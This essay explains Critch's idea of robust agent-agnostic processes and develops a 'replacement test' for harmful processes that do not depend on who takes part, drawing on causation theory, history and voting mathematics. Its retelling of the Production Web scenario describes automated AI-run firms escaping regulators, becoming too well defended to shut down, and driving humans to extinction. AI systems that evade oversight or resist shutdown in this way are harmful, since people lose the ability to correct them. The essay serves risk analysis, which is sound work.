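# Replacing the participants: a test for harmful processes that do not depend on who takes part

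## The idea of a process that does not depend on who takes part

An agent-agnostic process involves several actors, and its course depends little on which actor carries out which step. An actor is any participant that makes choices, whether a person, a company, a state or an AI system. In a price war, for example, each shop cuts its prices because the others have, and a new owner of one shop would probably have to cut them too. Researchers who study risks from AI became interested in such processes because some harms might come about without any one system, company or government being the cause. Correcting or removing a single participant might then do little good.

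The term comes from Andrew Critch, who at the time worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Andrew Critch*. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, Critch drew attention to processes that have "a robust tendency to play out" whoever happens to carry out the individual steps. ("Multipolar" describes a world with several powerful actors in place of one.)

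Critch's first example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the rest keep heading for the restaurant and the distracted person tries to rejoin them. Critch called this robustness. The people at the front tend to choose the path while those at the back follow, and the people at the front may change several times on the way. "Leader" and "follower" are roles, meaning positions in the process that different actors could fill. The walk is agent-agnostic because it goes on much the same whoever fills these roles.

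Critch's name for these processes joins the two properties, but either can occur alone. Suppose a guide is leading tourists to a restaurant that only the guide can find. Tourists who stop to take photographs catch up, and if a phone call delays the guide, the group waits. The walk is robust against these interruptions. But if one of the tourists took the guide's place, the group would probably eat somewhere else. A telephone chain is the reverse. Each person on a list calls the next, and the order of the names hardly matters, since anyone can make a phone call. But if one person is out, nobody further down the list gets the message.

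The restaurant example is also a weaker test than it seems. The walkers who change places all belong to the same group and all want dinner, so the example shows only that the group can reshuffle its own members. Replacing one of them with a stranger who would rather go home is a harder test, and it is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a different company or president would have acted otherwise.

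Critch concluded from the walk that it can be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by talking the whole group out of going than by talking only that person out of it. He suspected that some of the ways AI could lead to human extinction are similar, in that shutting down or correcting a particular system or company would not prevent extinction, and might even be harder than changing the structure within which all the systems and companies operate.

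### The Production Web

To make the suspicion concrete, Critch wrote a story, the Production Web, and then rewrote it with different actors doing the work. In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies use it to build "management assistant" software. Managers find that the software can direct their staff itself, and companies that make little use of it fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities start trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually, these firms together need nothing from companies outside the web. One firm in the web develops software that also does engineering work, and within a few years machines have replaced the human workers at most of these firms. The workers receive generous retirement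 packages.

The trouble builds slowly. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to purely digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can make a legal case that consumers are harmed. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them for basic needs. Arable land, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until humans die out.

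All three versions end the same way, but version 1b starts with engineers. The first product is a coding assistant, and engineers automate their own jobs. Some companies use the assistant to produce negotiating software, and an automated manager arrives only later. In version 1c, managers are again automated first, but some banks adapt by automating heavily to keep up with the flow of transactions, so companies don't need to bypass them. Governments in 1c also resist more, demanding regular reports on what companies spend and how society will benefit. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom, while stricter countries either follow or lose importance.

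These variants are replacement tests carried out in imagination. Critch changed who performs a step, ran the story forward and compared the trajectories. A trajectory is the course of the process over time, described by whichever outcome the analyst has chosen to follow. In his case it ran from less automation to more, from more human control to less, and finally from human existence to nonexistence. Compared with 1a, variant 1b changes which profession software takes over first, and 1c changes which institutions handle the money. He never replaced one particular company or executive with another, and could hardly have done so, because the companies in the story have no names and no characters.

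The variants are weak evidence because Critch wrote both the swap and its result. Versions 1b and 1c skip long passages with a note that the details are the same as in 1a, and they reuse its ending almost word for word. They clarify what it would mean for the outcome to stay the same when the participants change, and they show that several routes to it are coherent as stories. They don't show whether a real economy would take any of those routes. On this point, Critch argued only that readers who can easily picture the stories probably can because they find the background market forces realistic.

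Critch also wrote that it does not matter how or when governments and banks fall behind the companies, "only that they fall behind eventually." The story would therefore not hold if a regulator kept pace. Version 1c includes somewhat more vigorous regulators and has competition between countries defeat them, but Critch chose that outcome.

### What holds the process on course

Critch argued that if such a process is robust, some kind of control loop is probably keeping it so. A control loop detects departures from a course and corrects them, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure. A company that automates more slowly than its rivals charges higher prices and closes fewer deals, so it either speeds up or loses its place to a faster company. This mechanism works the same way whether managers or engineers lose their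 jobs first, provided that both kinds of work end up running at machine speed.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, retells the story with two separate pressures to automate. Companies gain speed by automating internally, and they gain more by preferring to deal with other fully automated companies, which answer faster. The second pressure closes the loop of production and consumption, since each automated company gives its trading partners a reason to automate. Some companies insist on keeping human workers at the centre of their operations, but they quickly fall behind on cost. Eventually almost every company has either automated fully or shut down.

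Unlike the stray walker in the restaurant example, who comes back, a stray company may disappear, and the process continues because other companies take over its customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives a similar account of how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any coordinated grab for power, as those who resist the pressure to hand work to machines are eventually replaced by those who do not. In this account, replacing participants is part of how the process runs, as well as a test an outside observer might try.

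How strong the loop is remains an empirical question, and critics have doubted that it is as strong as the stories require. A reviewer who otherwise praised Critch's essay objected that nearly all the scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, when big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) made a related complaint about more recent scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. He argued that their feedback loops only reinforce the danger and that they underplay the individuals and organised groups who might push back. The complaint fits version 1a of the Production Web fairly well, but it fits 1c less well because people there appeal for a shutdown and governments tighten their demands. That opposition fails in 1c, but the story doesn't show how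 often such opposition would fail.

Critch came closest to a formal description of robustness when he addressed readers who would like to regard the process itself as an agent, which he advised against for the purposes of the post. He imagined the process running on a set of "host agents" and required that it tend "to keep functioning" when someone interferes with the part that any one host carries out. An investigator could test this without deciding whether the process is an agent, by interfering with one host and seeing whether the process continues.

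Critch wrote, "Not all RAAPs are bad", and endorsed a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for market-like competition among providers of regulation, which he read as an attempt to set up a RAAP that would protect society. He also saw beneficial control loops in what social scientists call high-reliability organisations, which manage hazardous operations with very few accidents. He considered it harmful for AI companies to race to lower their safety standards, because a company that keeps its standards falls behind, but he noted that races to the top also have precedents.

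Critch treated preventing these processes as a problem of mechanism design, because the structure of the interaction makes them more or less likely. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules under which participants pursuing their own ends produce an acceptable joint result. In the Production Web, that would mean easing the pressure to produce and introducing more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. An agent-focused approach would try to give every participant strong preferences against pushing humans aside. Critch thought both kinds of intervention were valuable and arguably necessary. Several of his readers replied that well-aligned AI systems, meaning systems that do what their users want, would prevent most of the harm by themselves.

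### Roles, and the word "robust"

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch credits with input on the concept, explained "agent-agnostic" somewhat differently in a comment under the post. He uses the term for settings where the major decisions are "better explained through reference to roles" than to particular agents. His example is the relationship between producer and consumer in a market. On this view, the choices of particular firms do not fully explain how a market fails, and understanding the failure requires asking whether the market contains monopolies, where regulation comes in, whether companies are likely to capture their regulators, and whether unions exist.

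Critch's definition concerns what would happen if the participants were replaced, while Gilbert's concerns what best explains the decisions that were made. The two often agree, but not always. In a penalty shoot-out, the roles of kicker and goalkeeper explain nearly everything the players try to do, but the result depends heavily on who is kicking. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the role of guesser explains almost nothing about why any person chose a particular number, but replacing one guesser barely changes the average. An investigator who finds that roles explain behaviour well has good reason to expect that the actors are replaceable, but still has to check whether replacing them would change the outcome.

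Critch also wondered whether "resilient" would be better than "robust" in the other half of the name, and asked for opinions. One commenter preferred "resilient", saying that in everyday speech "robust" suggests something very hard to change, while "resilient" suggests something that recovers after a change. The commenter proposed saying that the outcome is robust because the process is resilient. Writers on complex systems similarly distinguish systems that carry on through a disturbance from systems that recover from it.

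The restaurant walk shows both robustness, because the group never stops heading for the restaurant, and resilience, because the distracted walker falls behind and then catches up. Critch's original term is still the usual one, but the distinction affects what an observer would see. A resilient process may look badly disturbed a week after a participant leaves and normal a year later, so someone who checks only once, early on, could wrongly conclude that the process depends on that participant.

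### The replacement test

The replacement test is the question behind all of these examples: would the trajectory have stayed largely the same if a different actor had taken this one's place? Critch did not present it as a test, and his post offers no measure of agent-agnosticism and no threshold for calling a process agent-agnostic. He hedged throughout, describing roles as "somewhat agnostic" as to who fills them and processes as "not particularly sensitive" to who does what. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) recalled concluding in about 2015 or 2016 that risks from many interacting actors, being "harder to operationalize", would be more neglected than risks from a single system.

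Using the sentence requires choosing an outcome first. For example, versions 1a and 1c of the Production Web both end in human extinction, but they differ in whether banks survive. More processes will pass the test if the chosen outcome is vague.

The sentence also does not specify where the substitute comes from. The set of candidates, or replacement pool, can by itself determine the answer. In the 2024 essay, Critch returned to the Production Web under the name "industrial dehumanization" and predicted that between 1 and 10 percent of people would willingly tolerate it and would gain power as it went on. If that is right, a chief executive drawn at random from the whole population would usually object, but one drawn from the people whom an automating economy promotes might well not.

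The test can also vary in how many actors are replaced. Critch's clause about host agents mentions interference with one of them, which is single replacement. Joint replacement, in which several or all of the actors change at once, could have a different result, just as persuading the whole group to skip the restaurant differs from persuading one walker. There may be a tipping number, the smallest number of actors whose simultaneous replacement changes the outcome.

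"Largely the same" also needs a threshold. The replacement effect is how much replacing an actor changes the chosen outcome or its probability, and Critch did not say how small it must be. A delay is hard to classify. If more cautious companies delayed the final outcome of the Production Web by thirty years, it would still be the outcome Critch described, but governments would have had thirty more years to stop it.

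## What must be specified before the test can be run

To run the replacement test in a way that others can check, an investigator must first specify the system and its roles, the outcome, the time horizon, the intervention, the replacement pool, and how much change counts.

Suppose three firms, A, B and C, are racing to release a new home battery. All three would like more time for safety tests, because a faulty battery can catch fire, but the first to release will probably win most of the customers. It is January, and firm A plans to release in March.

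### Six choices

The system is whatever the investigator treats as part of the process. If it includes only the three firms, the analysis leaves out a fourth company that would buy A's factory if A went bankrupt. The investigator also has to decide what comes with a role. A new chief executive at A takes over its factory, staff, debts and March plan, and may have little left to decide. A new company that enters the market in A's place brings its own factory and plan, so replacing the company is a much larger change than replacing its chief executive.

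If the chosen outcome is "firm A releases in March", it cannot happen once another company has taken A's place, so the race fails the test by definition. "The firm in A's place releases in March" avoids that problem, but the month still reflects A's timetable. "Someone releases within two years" leaves out both the name and the month. "Somebody sells a battery" would survive almost any replacement, but it is too broad to be useful to anyone worried about fires.

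The time horizon needs to be chosen separately from the outcome. Losing A might matter a great deal over six months but hardly at all over ten years, because by then some firm would very probably have released a battery. Longer horizons, like coarser outcomes, tend to make a process look more agent-agnostic.

An intervention can remove an actor, replace it or alter it. Removing A leaves two firms in the race, while replacing it with another company leaves three. Altering A means keeping the firm and changing one thing about it, such as its debts. The results can differ. If A is rushing because it has to repay a loan in April, a new chief executive would probably rush too, but more time to repay might end the rush. The date also matters, since a swap in the last week of February may come too late to affect a March release.

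Each candidate in the replacement pool has some probability of filling the vacant place. The pool could include every battery company in the world, or only those that A's investors would have backed. If those investors back only companies that promise an early release, the narrower pool contains no cautious firms, even if the industry has many. The narrower pool is useful for finding out who would have taken A's place without outside help. A regulator who could change the rules of entry has reason to consider the wider pool.

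Finally, before seeing the result, the investigator should set a threshold for how much change counts. Ten percentage points might be reasonable for a commercial release but would be far too high for a rare disaster. A substitute who cut the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent would halve the danger while changing the probability by only one point.

### The replacement effect

With these choices made, the replacement effect for a particular substitute b is

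R(b) = d(P₀, P_b)

Here P₀ is the probability distribution of the outcome without the intervention, which gives the chance of each possible result by the chosen horizon. P_b is the distribution after b has replaced the actor and the other actors have responded as they see fit. The function d measures the distance between the two distributions. For a yes-or-no outcome, the natural measure is the absolute difference between the two probabilities. For a date, d should also reflect how far the date moves, because otherwise a one-day delay would count as much as a ten-year delay.

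If the pool gives each candidate b a probability Q(b), the average replacement effect is the sum of Q(b) × R(b) over all candidates. The test should measure each effect before averaging. For example, an outcome might have a 50 percent chance, which half the candidates would raise to 70 percent and the other half would lower to 30 percent. Averaging the chances first gives 50 percent again, as if the choice of substitute did not matter, although every candidate would have changed the chance by 20 points.

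Some invented figures show how this works in the battery race. Firm A has a 50 percent chance of releasing in March and an 80 percent chance of releasing within two years. B and C each have a 60 percent chance of doing so within two years. For simplicity, the firms succeed or fail independently. The chance that all three fail to release within two years is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 3.2 percent, so the chance that at least one releases is 96.8 percent.

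A typical competitor in A's place would have a 5 percent chance of being ready in March, but the same 60 percent chance as B and C over two years. A firm that refuses to race would spend three years on safety tests and release nothing within the horizon. How B and C would respond to such a firm is uncertain, so the table gives three possibilities.

| Outcome | Substitute for A | Chance before | Chance after | Replacement effect |
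|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm in A's place releases in March | Typical competitor | 50% | 5% | 45 points |
| Someone releases within two years | Typical competitor | 96.8% | 93.6% | 3.2 points |
| Someone releases within two years | Refuses to race; B and C carry on as before | 96.8% | 84% | 12.8 points |
| Someone releases within two years | Refuses to race; B and C relax, to 40% each | 96.8% | 64% | 32.8 points |
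| Someone releases within two years | Refuses to race; B and C speed up, to 70% each | 96.8% | 91% | 5.8 points |

With a threshold of 10 points, swapping A for a typical competitor makes a large difference to the March release but hardly affects whether someone releases within two years. The verdict therefore changes with the outcome being tested, even though the swap is the same. It changes again if the substitute refuses to race, unless B and C speed up to win the customers that A would have had.

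The last three rows differ only in what the rivals do, so an investigator who knows exactly how the substitute would behave still can't work out the replacement effect. B and C might relax because they were hurrying mainly to keep up with A, or they might see an opportunity. The investigator needs evidence about B and C to decide between these.

A longer horizon can also turn a failure into a pass. Suppose that B and C relax, but each still has a 90 percent chance of releasing within five years. There would then be a 99 percent chance that someone releases by that time, so the replacement effect could hardly exceed one percentage point.

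### When the process drives the substitute out

So far the cautious firm has stayed in A's place for the whole two years, which may be unrealistic. Its investors could lose patience in the autumn, and by the following January it might have sold its factory to firm D, which would start racing at once. B and C, which had slowed down, would speed up again. If the probability of a release within two years is then 90 percent, the replacement effect at the horizon is 6.8 points and the race passes the test.

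That pass differs from the one in the second row of the table, where the typical competitor raced from the start. During the cautious firm's year, people probably had fewer untested batteries in their homes, and a regulator had time to write a safety standard. Someone who recorded the outcome only at the end of the second year would miss these differences. Comparing the two trajectories at several dates is better because it distinguishes a process that recovered from a disturbance from one that was never disturbed.

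The two passages also call for different remedies. Investors forced the cautious firm out of the race, and that could be prevented, for instance by putting the firm under a foundation that has enough money for three years and no right to sell. An investigator can check for this kind of removal by running the test twice, once allowing the substitute to fail and once keeping it in place for the whole horizon. If the effect is small when the substitute can fail and large when it cannot, the process depends on selecting its participants, and protecting unusual ones might change the outcome. If the effect is small both times, protection would achieve little, either because the role leaves its holder no real choice or because the other participants offset what the holder does.

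The Production Web also relies on selection, because companies that automate too slowly are displaced. The run in which the substitute cannot fail would therefore be more informative for this case, but Critch's variants never include it. A separate dispute is partly about whether AI systems that reliably do what their users want would count as substitutes that cannot fail.

### Explaining a kind of outcome

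Several philosophers have argued that choosing a coarse outcome is legitimate, though it can look like a trick for making any process pass. Their reason is that a particular event and the kind of event it belongs to often have different explanations.

Alan Garfinkel made the point with foxes and rabbits in *Forms of Explanation* (1981), a book about explanation in the social sciences. Suppose there are many foxes and one catches a rabbit. We could explain the rabbit's death by the large number of foxes, or by the rabbit's passing close to this fox at this moment. Garfinkel argued that these explanations answer different questions. The rabbit's path explains why this fox killed it then and there, but not why a fox killed it at all, since on another path it might well have met another fox.

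The example suits the test because there are many foxes and they differ little in what they do to rabbits. If only one fox lived in the valley, the rabbit's path past it would explain the death at either level of detail. A race among three firms falls somewhere between these cases, because two others could take the place of any firm that drops out.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's *Program Explanation* (1990) offers an account of how a general condition, such as the number of foxes, can explain an outcome even though individual foxes do all the catching. It compares such conditions with a computer program, which ensures that a suitable event will occur in the machine, although electrical currents produce that event. Pettit has also used the example of a sealed flask that cracks when the water inside it boils. A particular molecule breaks the glass, but if it had missed, another would have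 struck, because boiling water is full of fast molecules. A person who knew only which molecule broke the glass would not know that another would have done so. Similarly, the race among the battery firms makes it likely that some firm will release early, although a particular firm does the releasing.

Christian List and Kai Spiekermann brought the idea closer to a test in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science* (2013). They accepted that every political event results from what individuals think and do, but argued that an explanation has to refer to social facts when a regularity would persist despite changes in the individual attitudes and behaviour that make it up. Otherwise, an explanation in terms of the individuals may be right. Their changes are broader than replacement, because they can keep the same people and alter only who holds which opinion. A process could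 therefore pass a replacement test and still fail theirs if all the available substitutes happened to share the same opinions.

*Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward 2006) gives the most detailed account of what it means for a causal claim to survive changes in circumstances. A causal claim is sensitive if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail if they differed in various ways, and insensitive to the extent that it would still hold. Woodward took the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who contrasted two ways of causing a death. In the sensitive case, Lewis writes a strong letter of recommendation, the candidate gets the job, other applicants take other jobs, and people marry and have children they would not otherwise have had. Those children will eventually die, so their deaths depend on the letter, but countless small differences would have meant they were never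 born. In the insensitive case, someone shoots a victim at point-blank range, and only something remarkable could prevent the death.

In the battery race, the competition is the cause, the early release is the effect, and the identities of the firms are background conditions. Calling the race agent-agnostic then means that the claim "competition led to an early release" is insensitive to who was competing. Woodward noted that a claim's sensitivity depends partly on how finely it describes the events. For example, the claim that Suzy's rock will shatter a bottle in some way is much less sensitive than the claim that it will shatter the bottle in one exact way, because a slight change in conditions would scatter the glass differently.

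Woodward's account also helps specify the replacement pool. He suggested fixing a set of possible background conditions, with a measure over the set, and asking whether the causal relationship holds in most of them or only in a few. The measure plays the same role as the probabilities Q(b). In his example, a gene produces a certain trait only when the organism develops between 15 and 18 degrees Celsius. The link looks especially sensitive if other temperatures are common where the organism lives. Likewise, cautious firms should get more weight if investors often back them than if investors rarely do.

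People will disagree about which changes are too far-fetched to include. Woodward observed that subject matter often guides the choice. Economists care whether their generalisations would hold when costs or information change, but not whether they would hold after surgery on everyone's brain. He also suggested getting around such disagreements by stating sensitivity relative to a particular set of changes. Two readers can then agree about what would happen if a battery firm had three years' patience, even if one of them finds such a firm absurd. A verdict on a process should therefore always come with its replacement pool.

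There is no similar way to settle how finely to describe the outcome. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argued that Woodward's 2003 account of causal explanation puts no effective limits on the choice of variables, so it either cannot favor general explanations over detailed ones or favors ones that are too general. If that is right, an investigator cannot use the theory of causation to choose between "releases in March" and "releases within two years". The choice has to depend on what made the process worth studying. Someone worried about fires can ignore the month of the release, but a description that left out the number of untested batteries sold would be too coarse.

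### Another general in Napoleon's place

Marxists and their critics argued over a replacement test long before anyone gave it that name. In *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898), the Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov replied to the critic Sainte-Beuve, who had suggested that a few accidents, such as a brick falling on Robespierre or a bullet hitting Bonaparte, could have given the French Revolution the opposite outcome. Plekhanov thought not. If Bonaparte had died at the Battle of Arcole, other generals would have fought his campaigns with less brilliance, and France would still have won because it had the best soldiers in Europe. Someone else would probably have become dictator too. The French middle class wanted a "good sword" to restore order, and after one candidate fell at Novi, people mentioned Moreau, MacDonald and Bernadotte before they mentioned Bonaparte. (The man who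 fell at Novi was Joubert, whom Plekhanov confused with Jourdan.)

Plekhanov was fairly explicit about the outcome. A general more peaceful than Napoleon might not have turned all of Europe against France. The Bourbon kings would then never have returned, and Louis-Philippe might have come to the throne in 1820 or 1825 instead of 1830. Plekhanov counted these as changes in the "individual features" of events that left their "general trend" alone. He treated timing the same way. If Robespierre had died in January 1793, his party would still have lost power, though perhaps in a different month.

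By Plekhanov's own account, the replacement effect was small for the broad development of French society and large for war and peace in Europe. A reader could accept the same history without preferring the broad outcome. Plekhanov preferred it because he believed economic development drives everything else, which is the theory he was defending.

Plekhanov also admitted that a single replacement could sometimes matter a great deal. In 1761, Austrian and Russian troops had Frederick II of Prussia surrounded, but the Russian general Buturlin hesitated for twenty days and then withdrew most of his men. Plekhanov asked what would have happened if Buturlin had been more resolute, which is an alteration, or if a man like the general Suvorov had stood in his place, which is a replacement. He allowed that the history of Prussia might have been different in either case. He argued that the organisation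 of a society determines how much any individual can do from a given position. Louis XV's weakness for Madame de Pompadour, who kept an incompetent general in his post, harmed France because Louis was king. The same weakness in the king's cook would have had no historical importance.

The organisation of society also determines who is available. Plekhanov noted that, among Napoleon's most famous generals and marshals, Lannes was a dyer in 1789, Augereau a fencing master, Brune a compositor and Gouvion Saint-Cyr an actor. Such men had almost no chance of high command under the old monarchy. The Revolution created the vacancy for a military ruler and also supplied the candidates. Drawing substitutes for Napoleon from the officers of 1785 would therefore test a different process.

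Plekhanov thought that observers overrate people like Napoleon because of an "optical illusion". By taking the role, Napoleon prevented other generals from playing it, so nobody saw what they could have done, and people credited him personally with the power that came with the position. The same applies to companies, since a dominant firm hides what its rivals would have managed without it. But nobody saw the substitutes succeed either, so although the illusion is a reason to be less confident that Napoleon was irreplaceable, it is not evidence that another general, such as Moreau, would have done as well.

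The American philosopher Sidney Hook pressed that weakness in *The Hero in History* (1943). He recalled that William James had once teased the sociologist Herbert Spencer by asking whether, if Shakespeare had died in infancy, another mother in Stratford would have produced a duplicate. Engels, Hook wrote, in effect said yes, and allowed only that the substitute might be somewhat better or worse. *The Philosophy of History and Necessity* (A.A.B., 1943), a hostile review, records Hook's central objection. Engels had treated a great social need as enough to produce a great man, and Hook asked how he could know that anyone would appear.

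Hook objected, in effect, that Engels assumed the replacement pool was never empty. This is a strong objection to the general claim, but a weaker one to Plekhanov's argument about Napoleon. Plekhanov could name several ambitious generals who had armies and wanted power, though he had to guess what they would have done with that power.

According to *Analysis of the Hero* (1945), The Spectator's review of Hook's book, he held that Europeans would have discovered America without Columbus, but that the October Revolution of 1917 would not have happened without Lenin, who overcame opposition from his own party. New World Encyclopedia's *Sidney Hook* summarises his view as the idea that an individual can decide which way a society goes when it is at a turning point. If so, replacing the person in the same role can have a small effect one year and a large effect the next, so an investigator has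 to specify when the swap takes place.

A.A.B. answered Hook by choosing a broader outcome. Hook had endorsed the view that a Persian victory over the Greeks would have made the politics and culture of Europe profoundly different. A.A.B. replied that the Roman economy had reached a dead end and that feudalism would have followed, "Invasions or no invasions". Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because one side was talking about political institutions and the other about economic systems. But A.A.B. also denied that politics and culture could differ profoundly without the economy differing too. Restating the question more carefully cannot settle that claim, because it is about how the outcomes are connected.

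### If a substitute was always waiting

Suppose firm A releases a battery in March, and one unit catches fire and destroys a family's house. Firm B was ready to sell the family an equally bad battery in April. If A had not released its battery, the family would probably have lost its house anyway, so the replacement effect is close to zero. This seems to mean that A did not cause the fire. B certainly didn't, because its battery never reached the house, so the test appears to show that nobody did.

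The argument assumes that a cause must make a difference to whether its effect occurs. On the usual definition, which Hitchcock (2007) gives in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, one event counterfactually depends on another if it would not have occurred had the other not occurred. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, accepts that such dependence is enough for causation, at least in one sense of the word, but notes that the simplest theory, which also requires it, fails for well-known reasons. The standard reason is that an effect may not depend on its cause when there is a backup. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't, her throw breaks the bottle even though it would have broken without her throw.

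Woodward argued that causes still make a difference in such cases once one controls for the other potential causes. To find out whether Suzy's rock broke the bottle, one imagines Billy absent and asks whether the bottle would still break without her throw. Similarly, to find out whether A's release caused the fire, one imagines B out of the market. Without B's battery available, a family that did not buy A's would still have its house. A was therefore a cause of the fire, even though B was ready to sell a similar battery.

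The replacement test instead leaves B free to step in, to find out whether fires of this kind depend on which firms are in the market. A near-zero replacement effect therefore doesn't show whether A caused this fire. It suggests that the race made it likely that some family would lose a house to an untested battery, and that A's release explains why this family lost its house this spring.

Critch drew a similar distinction for the Production Web. One explanation is that many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part and none being the main cause. Another is that competitive pressure gradually removed humans from control and then drove them to extinction. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* treats these explanations as compatible, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body.

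The family's complaint is about what A did, so A's chief executive doesn't answer it by saying that someone else would have sold the battery. That claim may be true, but it is about the kind of outcome. Someone who robs a shop is still to blame even if another robber was waiting round the corner.

The claim may also be false. It depends on the replacement pool and on how everyone else would have responded, and the person making it usually has an interest in believing it. In the table, a refusal to race lowered the chance of a release within two years by between 5.8 and 32.8 points, depending on what B and C did. A chief executive who assumes without evidence that rivals will speed up has assumed what needs to be shown. The chiefs of all three firms could also offer the same excuse, and each could be right about a refusal by their own firm alone, even if a joint refusal would have prevented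 the release.

The excuse is strongest when the substitute is known and would do worse. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job researching them. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. Someone who judges actions only by their results would tell George to accept. Williams objected that this reasoning ignores the special responsibility people have for their own actions and for the commitments they live by. Even if only results matter, the excuse can show that accepting the job was the better choice, but it does not show that George had no part in any weapons he went on to make.

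A small replacement effect does matter when choosing a remedy. Dismissing A's chief executive would prevent few fires if every likely successor would also release early. Fining firms for releasing untested batteries would change how all the candidates behave, because the fine applies to B, to C and to anyone else who might take A's place.

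## How much replacement a process can withstand

An analyst needs at least four measurements to describe how robust a process is: the size of the effect of replacing one participant, the number of simultaneous replacements the process tolerates, the range of substitutes it tolerates, and the speed of its recovery. A process that continues after one participant is replaced may collapse when ten are replaced at once. It may tolerate ordinary newcomers but not one fanatic, and it may take a week or ten years to recover from a disturbance.

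### One voter or all of them

Suppose 101 people choose between A and B by majority vote, and each decides by flipping a fair coin. After the count, a stranger replaces one voter and flips a new coin. The stranger can change the result only if the other 100 votes are split 50 to 50, which happens about 8 percent of the time. Even then, the new coin agrees with the old one half the time, so replacing one voter changes the result about 4 percent of the time.

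Replacing all 101 voters with strangers makes the second result independent of the first, so the two differ 50 percent of the time. Replacing ten voters changes the result about 14 percent of the time, and replacing fifty changes it about a third of the time.

Committed substitutes lead to the same figures. Replacing one coin-flipper with someone who always votes for A raises A's chance from 50 to 54 percent, and replacing every voter this way raises it to 100 percent. With a threshold of 10 points, the vote passes the test when any single voter is replaced but fails when all of them are.

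Now suppose A comes with a tax rebate, so that anyone who takes part votes for A with probability 0.9. A usually gets about 91 votes, and the chance that B wins is about 1 in 10²⁴. Redrawing one voter, or even all of them, makes no practical difference. The table also includes two weaker pressures.

| Chance that each voter picks A | Chance that A wins | Result changes after redrawing one voter | Result changes after redrawing all voters |
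|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4.0% | 50% |
| 55% | 84% | 2.4% | 26% |
| 60% | 98% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 90% | Practically 100% | Practically never | Practically never |

A mild pressure on each voter can make the result nearly certain if there are enough independent voters. This is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) states the theorem for voters who each lean towards the better of two options. As the number of voters grows without limit, the probability that the majority chooses the better option approaches one.

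Every row of the table passes the test with a 10-point threshold when one voter is replaced, but only the last two rows pass when all the voters are replaced. Passing the single-replacement test therefore does not show that the outcome is independent of who takes part. In the coin vote, the result depended entirely on who voted, but each voter had too little influence for replacing one to change it much.

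The choice of measure can also hide an effect. Suppose that 101 people vote by tossing coins, and A wins if an odd number of them vote for it. Any voter who switches reverses the result. Yet committing one voter to A in advance leaves A's chance at 50 percent, because the other 100 coins still decide whether the total is odd. *The Player's Effect* (Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues, 2008) uses this kind of rule to distinguish a player's influence, which is the probability of casting the deciding vote, from a player's effect, which is how much the expected result changes with that player's choice. Here, everyone has an influence of 1 and an effect of 0. An investigator who compared only the probabilities before and after a swap would conclude that nobody mattered. In a simulation, the investigator can easily check for this by rerunning the same vote with one choice changed and the others held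 fixed.

### When small effects add up

How small do the single effects have to be before an investigator can stop worrying about joint replacement? The Efron-Stein inequality, which Bradley Efron and Charles Stein published in 1981, gives an answer. Suppose a process has n roles and an independent draw fills each one. Then

Var(f) ≤ ½ × Σᵢ E[(f(X) − f(X⁽ⁱ⁾))²]

Here X is the full group of participants, and f(X) is the outcome they produce, expressed as a number. X⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same group with a fresh draw in role i. The variance on the left measures how much the outcome varies with the participants. It is at most half the sum of the expected squared changes in the outcome from replacing one participant at a time. The half appears because the average squared difference between two independent draws of the same quantity is twice its variance. *A variance bound for a general function of independent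 noncommutative random variables* (2018) uses this identity in its proof.

The inequality is simpler for a yes-or-no outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The squared change is 1 if a swap flips the result and 0 if it does not, so each term in the sum is the chance that replacing one participant flips the result. The variance is half the chance that replacing everyone flips it. Doubling both sides shows that the chance of a flip from replacing everyone is at most the sum of the chances from replacing each participant separately. This is because, when participants are replaced one after another, the result can end up different only if at least one swap changed it.

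Many negligible effects can add up to a large one. In the coin vote, 101 effects of 4 percent add up to about 400 percent, so the inequality guarantees nothing about joint replacement. When each voter picks A with probability 0.9, the effects add up to about 1 in 10²², so replacing everyone also has a negligible effect. The inequality guarantees that replacing all 101 participants changes the result at most 5 percent of the time only if the single effects average no more than about 0.05 percent, which is far stricter than a threshold of 10 points for each participant.

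The guarantee works in only one direction. In the 60 percent row of the table, the single effects add to about 50 percent, but redrawing everyone changes the result only 4 percent of the time. A large sum is a reason to test joint replacement, but it does not show that replacing everyone together would change anything.

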